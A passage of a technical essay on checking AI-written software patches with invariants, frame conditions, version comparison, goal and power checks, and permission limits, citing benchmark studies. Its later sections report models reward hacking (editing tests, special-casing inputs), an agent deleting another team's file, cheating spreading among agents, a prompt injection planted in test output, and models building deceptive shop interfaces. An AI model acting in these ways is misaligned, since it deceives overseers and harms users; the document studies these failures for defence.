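Even then, the proof depends on assumptions about how the program runs. One is that calls don't overlap. If two requests for 1,000 cents arrive together when 4,000 of 5,000 cents are already refunded, both might pass the check before either updates the record, and the shop would refund a total of 6,000. Another assumption is that integers have no maximum. In Java, adding 1 to the largest `int`, 2,147,483,647, gives a large negative number. After a refund of one cent, a request for 2,147,483,647 cents would therefore satisfy `refunded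 + amount ≤ paid`. (The equivalent test `amount ≤ paid - refunded` avoids this, because the difference always lies between 0 and `paid`.) A verifier that models overlapping calls and Java's integers would report both faults, but one that makes both assumptions would report neither.

### Comparing the old program with the new

Developers rarely declare everything they care about. A validator can make up for part of this by running both versions on the same inputs and looking for differences. Let D be the set of inputs that the patch shouldn't affect. The validator then checks

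$$\forall x \in D:\ P(x) = Q(x)$$

where P is the old program and Q the new one. For the patch that adds `amount > 0`, D contains all requests with a positive amount. On negative amounts the two versions ought to differ, since that is the purpose of the patch. Somebody therefore has to define D, or judge each difference that turns up.

The result also depends on what the validator compares. If it compares only `refunded`, it will miss a patch that pays the wrong customer, so it has to record the payments too. Because the old program is the standard, the validator will also miss any fault that both versions share. For example, an exact copy of the original refund function matches it on every input, including −500.

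*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much comparing a patched program with a carefully repaired version can add to other tests. Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 security flaws in C and C++ programs to fix. The best three agents passed on more than 97% of the tasks when the only test was the input that had originally crashed the program, and on 75% to 82% when the test used several crashing inputs. The best agents solved about half of the tasks when the program also had to match the repaired version on harmless inputs and pass the project's own tests. The researchers had picked flaws whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so the drop may be smaller for ordinary bugs.

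An example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, explains the drop. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single list. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes didn't, and at runtime mruby then read an ordinary value as if it were a list. An agent stopped the reported crash by adding a check, at the point where it occurred, that the value was a list. But if the first argument was itself a list, the check passed, and mruby treated that list as the complete set of arguments, so the program gave a wrong answer without crashing.

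In daily use, a validator has no carefully repaired version to compare with, but it can compare the patched program with the old one on inputs that don't trigger the fault. This would expose patches that break features that used to work. It wouldn't have exposed the wrong answers in mruby if the old program crashed on the inputs that produced them.

### Switching over live state

A patch can pass any of these checks and still fail as soon as it goes into service, because the checks usually begin with a fresh program. Zhang and colleagues restarted each system before testing it. The proof for the refund function also begins with a new order.

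The proof for the patch that saves the remainder assumes that an order without a saved remainder has had no refunds. This is true of every order that the new program handles from the beginning, but a real shop also has orders from the old program, which never saved a remainder. Suppose a customer paid 5,000 cents and had already received 4,000 back when the shop installed the patch. The order has no `remaining`, so the new function sets it to 5,000 and approves another refund of 5,000, which brings the total to 9,000. This can happen even though the tests passed and the proof was valid, because the program didn't start from the state that the proof assumed.

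The patch that adds `amount > 0` has a similar problem. If somebody exploited the old fault, the database may contain an order with `refunded` at −500. The corrected function will approve a refund of 5,500 cents for that order, as the original would have. Restarting the program doesn't help in either case, because the orders are stored in the database.

The validator therefore has to prove or check one more condition before it activates the patch. The invariant that the proof used, including anything the model added to it, must hold in the live state:

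$$I(s_{\text{live}})$$

The validator can check the stored orders despite Rice's theorem, because it only has to evaluate a formula on a finite number of them. It must do this while no refunds are in progress, or an order could change after the check. Orders that fail need their own repair. For the saved remainder, the shop can set `remaining` to paid − refunded for every old order, or the patch can use that expression instead of `paid` in its second line.

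Going back to the old version and then forward again can cause the same error, even if the first switch was correct. Suppose a customer has paid 5,000 cents and the new function refunds 1,000, leaving a saved remainder of 4,000. The shop then returns to the old version, which refunds another 3,000 without updating the remainder. When the shop reinstalls the patch, the record still shows 4,000 cents available, although only 1,000 are left. The validator therefore has to repeat the check at every switch, even for a patch it has already accepted.

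## What passes when the declarations are incomplete or wrong?

A validator that never makes a mistake still protects only what the developer has declared. Take the refund function with the added test `amount > 0`, and suppose a patch deletes a single plus sign, turning `refunded += amount` into `refunded = amount`:

```
if amount > 0 and refunded + amount ≤ paid:
    refunded = amount
    pay(customer, amount)
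```

The declared invariant, 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid, still holds. If the condition in the first line is true, `amount` is positive, and it is at most `paid` because `refunded` was at least 0. The patch sets `refunded` to `amount`, so the new value lies between 0 and `paid`. A verifier can prove this for every input and will accept the patch.

Now suppose a customer has paid 100 cents and asks for 60, then 40, then 60 again.

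| Request | Condition | `refunded` afterwards | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 + 60 ≤ 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 + 40 ≤ 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 + 60 ≤ 100 | 60 | 160 |

The original function would have refused the third request, because `refunded` would have been 100. With the patch, the customer can keep alternating between 40 and 60 indefinitely.

The developer wanted the shop never to pay back more than it received, but declared a limit on `refunded`, which is only a record of the payments. To connect the record to the money, let `sent` be the sum of all payments that the shop has sent for this order, whoever received them, and declare a second invariant, refunded = sent. The original function preserves it because both numbers rise by `amount`. With the patch, `refunded` is 40 after the second request and `sent` is 100, so the validator rejects it. A test that makes only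 one refund per order would have missed the fault, since `=` and `+=` give the same result when `refunded` starts at 0. (The payment software has to keep `sent`, out of the patch's reach.)

### What else must stay the same?

Both invariants would still hold if a patch changed the customer's delivery address after each refund. To rule this out, the developer needs a frame condition, the kind of statement that kept Spyder's compiler from undoing a raise. If M is the set of variables that a call may change, the frame condition is

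$$\forall v \notin M:\ v_{\text{after}} = v_{\text{before}}$$

For the refund function, M contains `refunded` for the order in question, and `sent`, which changes when the payment goes out. Listing what may change is much easier than listing what must not, and the short list also protects variables added to the program later.

The formula covers only the program's variables, so a patch could satisfy it and still e-mail the customer, write the customer's address to a public log or make every refund take ten seconds. The developer can forbid such effects one by one, but only after thinking of them. Banning all other effects would be safer but would also block a patch that adds a useful log entry.

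A patch also needs its own frame condition, which states where the new program must behave like the old one. The set D did this in the comparison of the two versions. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write such statements from a developer's description of a change, and sorts them into preserved, changed and new behaviour. In one example, a patch to Marshmallow, a Python library that checks data, was meant to make the library's URL checker accept file addresses without a host name, such as `file:///etc/passwd`. Both versions should accept valid web addresses and reject invalid ones (preserved behaviour), but only the new version should accept the file addresses (changed behaviour). When PatchGuru extended the changed behaviour to addresses beginning with `FILE`, it found a bug nobody had noticed: the new version rejected them.

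Le-Cong and colleagues explain that a complete specification of a patch must hold for every input, so its writer has to work out what should happen in each edge case. PatchGuru instead uses assertions that it tests only on chosen inputs. It gave 39 warnings on 400 real changes, each to a single function, and 24 of the warnings were correct. Twelve of those 24 identified previously unknown bugs.

Invariants and frame conditions don't require the program to do anything. A refund function with an empty body preserves both invariants and changes nothing it shouldn't, but no customer gets a refund. To exclude it, the developer must also declare that if `amount` is positive and `refunded + amount` is at most `paid`, then `refunded` rises by `amount` and the customer receives `amount`. For code this short, a complete declaration nearly repeats the function, and it would block any patch meant to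 change the refund rules.

### Missing, vacuous and false invariants

An invariant can be missing, as refunded = sent was at first. It can also be vacuous, meaning no patch could break it, or false, meaning it forbids something the program should do. A false invariant is most dangerous when a patch contains a matching error.

| Fault in the declarations | Example | Correct function | Harmful patch |
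|---|---|---|---|
| Missing invariant | Nothing links `refunded` to the payments | Passes | `refunded = amount` passes |
| Vacuous invariant | refunded ≤ paid or refunded > paid | Passes | Any patch passes |
| False invariant | refunded = 100 × sent | Fails | Usually fails too |
| False invariant with a matching patch | The same, and the patch records each refund at 100 times its size | Fails | Passes |

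*Invariant-based Program Repair* (Al-Bataineh, 2024) identifies missing declarations as the main reason for poor automatic repairs and proposes inferring invariants from test runs. But inferred invariants can leave out important properties. In one of the paper's examples, based on a real flaw in Apache software, a program reads characters one at a time and searches the text so far for a target. It began every search at the start of the text, and one run took 30 hours. A repair tool made each search continue from where the last one stopped. Daikon, a tool that lists properties that held throughout a program's runs, found the same invariants for the main variables before and after the patch. Al-Bataineh takes this to show that the patch preserves the program's behavior.

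However, the patch skips characters when applied to the published code. Suppose the text so far is "a" and the target is "b". The patched program compares position 0, finds no match and moves its position counter forward twice, to 2. If the next character is "b", it goes into position 1, which the patched program never checks. The original would have started again from 0 and found the match. The two programs can share every inferred invariant and still give different answers, as the two refund functions do.

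Vacuous invariants are rarely as obvious as the one in the table. Suppose the developer declares that refunded = sent for every order marked as closed. If a patch removes the line that marks orders as closed, the unchanged invariant still holds, but it no longer protects anything because there are no closed orders.

A tool that may rewrite declarations can also pass verification by making them vacuous. Mirchev and colleagues describe a program meant to find the first odd number in a list, whose postconditions (the declared conditions on its result) don't quite match the code. Replacing every postcondition with `true` would make verification succeed. To prevent this, they use a test, approved by a person, that requires the result for the list 2, 3, 4 to be at least 0. The verifier judges a call only by the function's postconditions, and `true` places no condition on the result, so the test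 fails even though the code gives the right answer.

A false invariant often shows up at once because the current program breaks it, but a validator that relies on tests may miss it. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) ran Daikon on nine C++ data structures and found that 7 of Daikon's 47 invariants were false. One said that the elements of a list are always in increasing order. Both the test runs and the separate tests meant to check the result had always added elements in that order. A validator that enforced this invariant would reject a correct patch that added a small number after a large one.

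The last row of the table needs two errors. Suppose the developer believes that the payment software counts in euros and declares refunded = 100 × sent. In fact it counts in cents, so the correct function fails. A model that tries to satisfy the declaration could write this:

```
if amount > 0 and refunded + 100 * amount ≤ paid:
    refunded += 100 * amount
    pay(customer, amount)
```

Both declared invariants now hold, and a customer who paid 5,000 cents can get back at most 50.

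Ko and colleagues concede that VerifiQuant has this weakness. For example, when a user enters a loan's interest rate as a percentage, the correct repair divides it by 100. If the contract wrongly specified division by 10 and the patch also divided by 10, the patch would match the contract on all five sampled inputs, and testing more inputs wouldn't reveal the error. The risk is probably greatest when one model writes both the contract and the patch, since a single misunderstanding can then produce both errors. A worked example from another source, such as a bank statement showing what a customer received, would expose them.

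### Measuring declarations with faulty variants

A developer can find gaps in the declarations before a patch does by breaking the program on purpose. This is called mutation testing when it measures tests, and it works for invariants in the same way. The developer makes several faulty variants of the program and counts how many of them break a declared invariant. For the refund function, four variants give this result:

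| Faulty variant | Breaks 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid? | Breaks either invariant once refunded = sent is added? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition removed | Yes | Yes |
| `=` in place of `+=` | No | Yes |
| Payment sent twice | No | Yes |
| Wrong customer paid | No | No |

The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{faulty variants that break a declared invariant}}{\text{all variants that behave differently from the original}}$$

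so the second invariant raises it from 1/4 to 3/4. The remaining variant passes because `sent` counts payments whoever receives them. If the developer counts only payments to the customer who placed the order, this variant fails as well and the score is 4/4. But the new definition opens a different gap, because a patch could now pay the customer correctly and send the same sum to a stranger. The developer has to declare both totals. A perfect score means only that the declarations exclude the faults somebody tried.

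The formula leaves out variants that behave like the original. Replacing `amount > 0` with `amount ≥ 1` makes no difference when amounts are in whole cents, so no declaration should reject it. Recognising such variants in a larger program can take a person some time, and any that remain in the count make the score too low.

Sun and colleagues applied this measure to invariants that an older model, GPT-4o, wrote for the nine data structures. When the model wrote only invariants, 77% of them passed the programs' unit tests. After the model also wrote test inputs and the software discarded or repaired any invariant that failed on them, all the remaining invariants passed the unit tests.

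The unit tests alone missed 1,057 faulty variants. With the invariants added, the tests caught 118 of these, or 11.2%. One variant set a hash table's load factor to −0.75 instead of 0.75. The unit tests passed, but the invariant that the load factor is positive failed.

The results varied widely between programs. The invariants caught 33 of the 101 missed variants of one list structure, but none of the 84 for the AVL tree, a search tree that keeps itself balanced. This is surprising because the model had found all three properties that Sun and colleagues wrote down for that tree. Some of the 84 variants may have behaved like the original. Others may have changed only functions that read the tree, and an invariant about the stored data can't detect faults in those functions.

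Sun and colleagues also asked one of the main developers of Z3, a widely used logic solver, to judge 56 invariants for one of its classes. He found 11 distinct invariants that were correct and useful, two of which Z3's developers had already written. Another 16 were correct but useless, for instance because the compiler already checked them, and 2 were wrong. Most of the rest were repeats. A model can suggest invariants that developers have overlooked, but someone still has to choose among them.

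Assertions about a particular patch can catch faults that existing tests miss. In PatchGuru's trial, the projects' existing tests caught 58% of the faulty variants, the model-written assertions caught 70%, and the two together caught 81%.

### Patches that pass their tests and are wrong

Most projects declare what they want mainly through tests, so wrong patches that pass the tests are the best evidence of how much they leave undeclared. Program repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests and correct if it fixes the problem. A plausible patch may be overfitted, meaning that it works for the cases the tests check and few others. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to 2015 papers by Qi and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, well before language models wrote patches.

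Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. A patch counts as solving a problem if it passes the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual check of 251 patches written by an agent using GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), a study of three later agents, points out that the benchmark skipped test files that the developers' fix hadn't modified. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that running all the available tests showed 7.8% of the plausible patches to be wrong. When compared directly with the developers' patch, 29.6% behaved differently, although a difference isn't always a mistake.

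Yu and colleagues found a larger share of wrong patches by writing better tests. Their tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.78%) from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for quality. This lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it to text first. The original test used only the password `secret`, which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail if a password were stored as a number.

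To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had a model write faulty variants of the correct patch that still passed the tests, then write new tests to reject them. They also added tests for code near the patch that no test had run. Together, these methods strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. An earlier tool, which simply had a model write more tests, strengthened them for 10.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may fail another correct solution. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that depended on details such as the exact wording of an error message. But three models voted on which variants were faulty, so a few of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes.

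Project maintainers apply standards that tests don't check. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by AI agents without being told who had written them. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure allows for disagreement among reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. It doesn't mean that half of the AI patches were wrong, because some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written. METR also notes that the agents couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human developer would.

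The wrong patches in these studies may not have come from attempts to cheat. The agent that wrote the patch for Mailspring's notification sound tested it, but in a simulation that left out the rule that blocked the sound.

### When a model works towards the check

Models sometimes aim at the check itself, which is called reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured it by giving models false declarations. They changed tests to contradict the written task, for example by requiring a function to report that 7 isn't prime, and told the models to follow the task and stop if a test was wrong. Any patch that passed the changed tests must therefore have broken the task's rules.

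GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, so patches should not be able to change them. Others wrote code that recognised the tested input and returned the expected value, or created objects that compared as equal to everything. These are matching patches like the one that recorded refunds at 100 times their size, except that the models had been told which side was wrong.

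Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests preserved their performance but didn't stop them from writing special cases. An option to stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A validator could offer the same option, so that a model can report a false invariant instead of writing a program to fit it.

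The average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38% when models could submit several times and see which tests had failed. A made-up example shows how retries could also raise the share of a validator's accepted patches that are bad. Suppose a model proposes 100 patches, 80 good and 20 bad, and the validator rejects 15 of the bad ones. Of the 85 accepted patches, 5 are bad, or about 6%. Now suppose the model revises the 15 rejected patches until they pass, fixing 10 and getting the other 5 past the checks while they are still bad. The developer gains 10 good patches, but 10 of the 100 accepted patches are now bad, or 10%.

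The models in ImpossibleBench are old, and current ones differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

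These rates don't show how many bad patches a validator would accept, because the tests also count agents that overstep a boundary without fooling any check. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A frame condition that protected files in use would have forbidden the deletion, whether the agent was cheating or careless.

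### Can the developer add a declaration after each failure?

Declarations can improve with use. When a bad patch gets through, the developer can add the invariant that would have stopped it, so that fault can't pass again. An added invariant can only make the validator stricter, so a project could build up a strong set over time, as it does with regression tests.

But somebody has to notice the failure first. With `refunded = amount`, every order in the database looks normal, and the shop finds out only when it compares its records with the bank's, after the money is gone. Trying faulty variants in advance avoids some of these losses, but only if a person or a model proposes the right variants.

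Adding invariants also has no natural end. If the declarations fixed the program's behaviour completely, only patches that make no visible difference could pass, such as a faster version of the same function. To allow useful changes, the developer has to leave some behaviour open, and this may let harmful changes pass too. Each added invariant may itself be false, in which case it blocks good patches or encourages patches that match the error.

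When several agents work together, a rejected patch can still do harm because other agents may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. A developer who adds an invariant after a failure should therefore also remove the offending patch from any record that other agents read.

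## Can a validator check that a patch adds no new goal?

The acceptance rule requires Goals(Q) ⊆ G, so that the patched program Q serves no purpose outside the declared set G. To apply the rule, a validator needs a way to find a program's goals. It can look for names, powers or purposes, and each requires a different check.

| Meaning of "no new goal" | What the validator compares | A refund patch that fails |
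|---|---|---|
| No new name | The goal names in the code with the declared list | Adds a goal called `sell_insurance` |
| No new power | What the old and new versions can read, change or contact | Sends each order to an advertiser's server |
| No new purpose | What the program is for, before and after | Talks customers out of their refunds |

### Goal names in the code

Python and TypeScript have no notation for goals, but some languages for programming agents do. Many of these follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes beliefs as what the agent takes to be true, desires as the states of the world it aims for, and intentions as the desires it is actively pursuing. In most such systems the developer writes the agent's plans in advance, so a validator can read the goals before the program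 runs.

In AgentSpeak, one of these languages, a typical plan consists of a goal, some conditions and a sequence of actions. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, gives the general form, which looks like this for a refund:

```
+!settle_refund(Order, Amount) :
    positive(Amount) & within_payment(Order, Amount)
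    <-
    record_refund(Order, Amount);
    pay_customer(Order, Amount).
```

The agent considers this plan only while it has the goal `settle_refund`. It checks the two conditions against its beliefs and, if both hold, carries out the two actions in order. If several plans fit, AgentSpeak selects one.

The exclamation mark shows that the agent is to achieve something, so a parser can collect every name that follows one. If Names(Q) is the set of these names, the check is

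$$\text{Names}(Q) \subseteq G$$

With G = {`settle_refund`}, the plan above passes, and a patch that adds a plan for `!sell_insurance` fails.

The check can reject useful patches because a plan can set subgoals among its actions. Suppose some refunds fail because the customer's card has expired. A sensible patch adds the subgoal `!get_new_account(Order)` and a plan that asks the customer for bank details. The check rejects the patch because the subgoal's name isn't in G, even though asking for bank details is part of settling the refund. Agents of this kind solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones, so a ban on new subgoals blocks many of the changes a developer would want.

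If the developer instead allows any subgoal that serves a declared goal, the model can add `!build_customer_profile(Order)` to the refund plan. This relaxed check would reject almost nothing in a program where every plan pursues a goal, because the validator could trace any active subgoal back, plan by plan, to a goal that no plan set, such as one the program started with. If G contains all of those goals, every active subgoal has a declared goal above it.

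A compromise is to keep a list of approved subgoals and have a person review each new one. The reviewer must read the plan as well as the name, because a plan called `get_new_account` could also pass the account number to somebody else.

A patch can also add an aim without adding a name. The model can put `send_advert(Order)` after the payment in the existing plan. It can also write a plan that has no goal, because AgentSpeak allows plans that respond to a change in the agent's beliefs, such as learning that a customer has been paid. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) proposes a language design that would prevent this second method. Every plan must state the task it achieves or maintains, and reactions to events belong inside such a plan. The model would then have to put the advertisement under a task, but it could choose `settle_refund`.

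Software can write plans without inventing goals. Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, takes a goal the developer has written as a logical formula and works out the conditions and actions. In one small game, the formula requires two agents to reach a treasure and mine it together. The tool finds moves that achieve this but cannot change the formula.

Robol and Giorgini (2026), in *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, take the opposite approach and let the agent generate its own goals. When the agent perceives something its current knowledge and goals can't use, a language-model module writes new goals and the code to pursue them. The agent keeps the behaviours that work and discards the rest. A prototype started with a description of a simulated world, a few basic functions and no goals specific to that world. It found workable goals by itself but struggled to retain what it had learned and to cope with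 more complex surroundings.

For this agent, G would be empty at the start, so the subset check would reject any goal the agent added, even though Robol and Giorgini designed it to add goals. Their own filter keeps behaviours that succeed. This removes useless code, but it would also keep a behaviour that succeeds at something nobody wants.

The name check may also become harder to use. Agiollo and Omicini see a trend among builders of agents based on machine learning to treat explicit beliefs and goals as unnecessary, and if a program has no written goals, the validator has no names to compare.

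### What can the new version do that the old one couldn't?

A check on powers works for programs in any language, because it looks at operations that reach beyond the program's own memory, such as opening a file, contacting a server or starting another program. If Powers(P) is the set of such operations available to the old program, the condition is

$$\text{Powers}(Q) \setminus \text{Powers}(P) = \varnothing$$

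which means that nothing remains when the validator removes the old powers from the new ones. Companies have begun to consider this for their own reviews. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), a report on an industry meeting about software supply chains, lists it among the new ideas that participants discussed for finding malicious changes.

A tool can look for powers in the code without running it. Google's *capslock* (2025), which analyses Go programs, follows each chain of function calls until it reaches a privileged operation in the standard library. A companion command, *capslock-git-diff* (2025), lists the powers that a package has gained between two revisions. Following the calls reveals when code reaches the network through the program's own modules, and Mailspring's import rules can't detect this indirect access.

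This method tends to report too much. Google's *Caveats* (2024) gives the example of a function that reads a file only if one of its parameters is true. The analysis assumes that any block of code might run, so it reports file access for every caller, even those that always pass false. A validator that relies on this method will reject some harmless patches.

Running the program has the opposite weakness. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) checks new versions of Python packages before an application uses them. A language model writes short programs that call the same functions as the application. Preflight runs these in a sandbox with each package version and records the servers they try to contact, the sensitive settings they read, the files they write and the programs they start. It then subtracts the old version's record from the new version's.

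A clean result from Preflight applies only to the functions that ran during the test. One test used a compromised release of LiteLLM, a package for working with language models. Preflight judged the release clean when the test programs used it as an ordinary client. When they ran its proxy server, which contained the malicious code, it tried to contact two new servers and started 12 new programs. In two other incidents, importing the package did not reveal the attack, but calling the functions that the application used did. In a separate trial, all 100 harmless packages passed.

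The old version also matters as a baseline. For one package, Jandali and colleagues had no suitable earlier release, so Preflight compared the new one with an empty record. The package was malicious, but two of the three suspicious network addresses that Preflight counted as evidence belonged to the sandbox.

New powers seem to be rare enough for a person to review. *GoLeash* (2025), which describes a system for restricting what each Go package may do, cites earlier research showing that a package's powers change little from one version to the next. But new features sometimes need new powers, so a validator that rejected every new power would also block some legitimate features.

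The developer can partly test whether a new permission is necessary by taking it away. *Aletheia* (2026) applies this idea to rules that people write for coding agents. In its example, a rule tells the agent to upload an archive to a server before it finishes reorganising some code. The paper's tool runs the task once with all permissions and once without access to that server. If the agent completes the reorganisation both times, the task can succeed without the access. For a refund patch that adds access to e-mail, the developer could block e-mail and see whether customers still get their money. If they do, the test shows only that refunds don't depend on e-mail. The e-mails may still be useful as receipts.

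The result also depends on how specifically the validator records each power. The shop's program already uses the network to reach the bank. If the validator records only "network access", it detects no new power in a patch that also sends customers' home addresses to an advertiser. Recording each server would catch this patch, but not one that writes the home address into the reference field of the bank payment, since the program was already allowed to send payments to the bank.

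### Limiting the agent that writes the patch

An agent can acquire a new goal while writing the patch, because it may treat text it reads as an instruction. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) give an example in *Authority Is Not a String*. A developer asks for a repair, and an attacker has planted a note in the output of a test. In the note, the attacker claims that a signing key has changed and asks the agent to write the new key into a source file. The attacker chose that key and could later use it to forge logins.

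The CapScope system limits the agent's permissions instead of trying to recognise such planted notes. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Software outside the model turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. When the main agent delegates part of the work, the helper gets only the permissions for that part. The helper that runs the tests can read the planted note but has no permission to edit source files, so the software blocks any attempt to edit them.

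Bouras and colleagues tried this on five small repairs in Python, with planted instructions in five different places and three attempts at each combination.

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all helpers | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
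| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped because the planted actions were ordinary, such as writing to a project file. Under CapScope, the model still picked up the attacker's goal and proposed the planted action in 34 runs, but the agent usually lacked permission to carry it out. The prediction also caused some failures. In two runs, it left out permission to edit the file that needed repair. The experiment used one model and small projects. Larger tasks would probably need broader permissions, which would let an attacker do more.

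Permissions can also last longer than the reason for granting them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which ties each temporary permission to a subgoal. In one task, an agent has to copy a timeout setting from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file and must request access to the second, which the task's contract allows. PORTICO withdraws the permission when the tests for that step pass. Only events from trusted software or an authenticated person determine whether the step is finished, so the agent can't keep the permission by claiming that work remains, or end the step by declaring it complete.

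In ten runs where an agent tried to reuse such a permission after the subgoal had closed, PORTICO blocked every attempt. A version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten.

PORTICO's results also illustrate the dilemma about subgoals. On tasks that needed access beyond the initial permissions, agents succeeded in 21% of runs when they couldn't request more and 87% when they could request temporary permissions. With a broad fixed list of permissions, they succeeded in 97% of runs, but some of the runs with this list went outside the task's scope. Letting agents request more access within declared limits therefore avoided most of the failures.

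Neither system makes a permitted action safe. For instance, an agent with permission to edit the refund function can rewrite it in any way. Bouras and colleagues state that a planted instruction can cause its reader to misuse any permission the reader legitimately has. In PORTICO, a mistake in the contract leads to a mistake in enforcement, and the system cannot control actions that bypass its tools.

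### The store-credit patch

Suppose the shop's refund function has grown a little. It now asks the customer to confirm the request, and it returns gift-card purchases as store credit:

```
if amount > 0 and refunded + amount ≤ paid and ask(customer, "Refund now?"):
    refunded += amount
    if gift_card:
        add_credit(customer, amount)
    else:
        pay(customer, amount)
```

A patch replaces the line `if gift_card:` with this one:

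```
    if gift_card or ask(customer, "Take store credit instead?"):
```

A customer who paid by bank card now gets an offer of store credit first, and gets money only after refusing it.

The patch adds no goal name. It adds no power either, since the function could already ask questions, give credit and send money. The declared invariants still hold. The condition on the first line keeps `refunded` between 0 and `paid`. If `sent` counts credit as well as money, as it must for gift cards, `refunded = sent` also holds, because the function gives out `amount` exactly once, as either credit or money.

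Whether the patch adds a goal depends on facts that aren't in the code. One developer might want the patch because customers get credit at once, while a bank transfer takes days. Another might want it because customers have to spend credit in the shop. Both would write the same line, so their programs would behave identically on every input. Rice's theorem limits what a validator can decide about a program's behaviour, but here even complete knowledge of that behaviour wouldn't reveal which developer wrote the patch.

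A shop may care less about the motive than about the effect on its customers. The effect depends partly on whether customers understand the question, whether they know they can insist on money, and how many press "yes" without reading. A validator can't determine any of this by running the program with simulated customers, because whoever writes the simulation decides how those customers respond.

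This kind of pressure on customers is common in code that models write. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models produce 1,080 parts of online shops, such as shopping carts and membership cancellation forms. Interaction designers found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of these parts. One cart had no way to remove an item, and one cancellation form emphasized the benefits the customer would lose. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better or worse.

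None of the prompts asked for deception, but some told the model to maximise sales and similar business figures. Those prompts raised the share of deceptive components by 15.8 percentage points compared with prompts that mentioned no one's interests. Telling the model to follow principles of user-friendly design lowered the share by only 5.8 points. The designers judged each component together with the model's written reasons for it, because its appearance alone often left the intention unclear.

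The declared goals can therefore permit the changes they are supposed to prevent. If G contains both "settle refund requests" and "increase sales", somebody could argue that the store-credit patch serves only declared purposes. A narrower goal, such as "return the customer's money promptly", weakens this argument. The subset condition also accepts a patch that serves no purpose at all, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Mailspring's button without a visible effect would pass for this reason.

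### Can a second model judge the purpose?

A validator could ask another language model whether a patch stays within the declared goals. The best available evidence on such reviews comes from repairs, where people can check afterwards whether the reviewer was right. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-part filter at Google on 174 human-reported bugs. Before the repair agent starts, a model reads the bug report and predicts whether the agent will succeed. If the model predicts failure, the agent doesn't attempt the repair.

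After the agent writes a patch, the system builds the program and runs the relevant tests. A model then reads the bug report and the original code and lists what a correct repair should do. A reviewing model compares the patch with this list and gives a verdict, and the system calculates a confidence score. Cambronero and colleagues checked the results with tests that neither the agent nor the reviewer had seen.

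| Filter | Chance that a patch fixes the bug | Bugs left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 174 |
| Prediction from the bug report | 21% | 39 |
| Prediction and a yes-or-no review | 29% | 33 |
| Prediction and the top quarter by confidence | 35% | 25 |
| Prediction and the top tenth by confidence | 53% | 12 |

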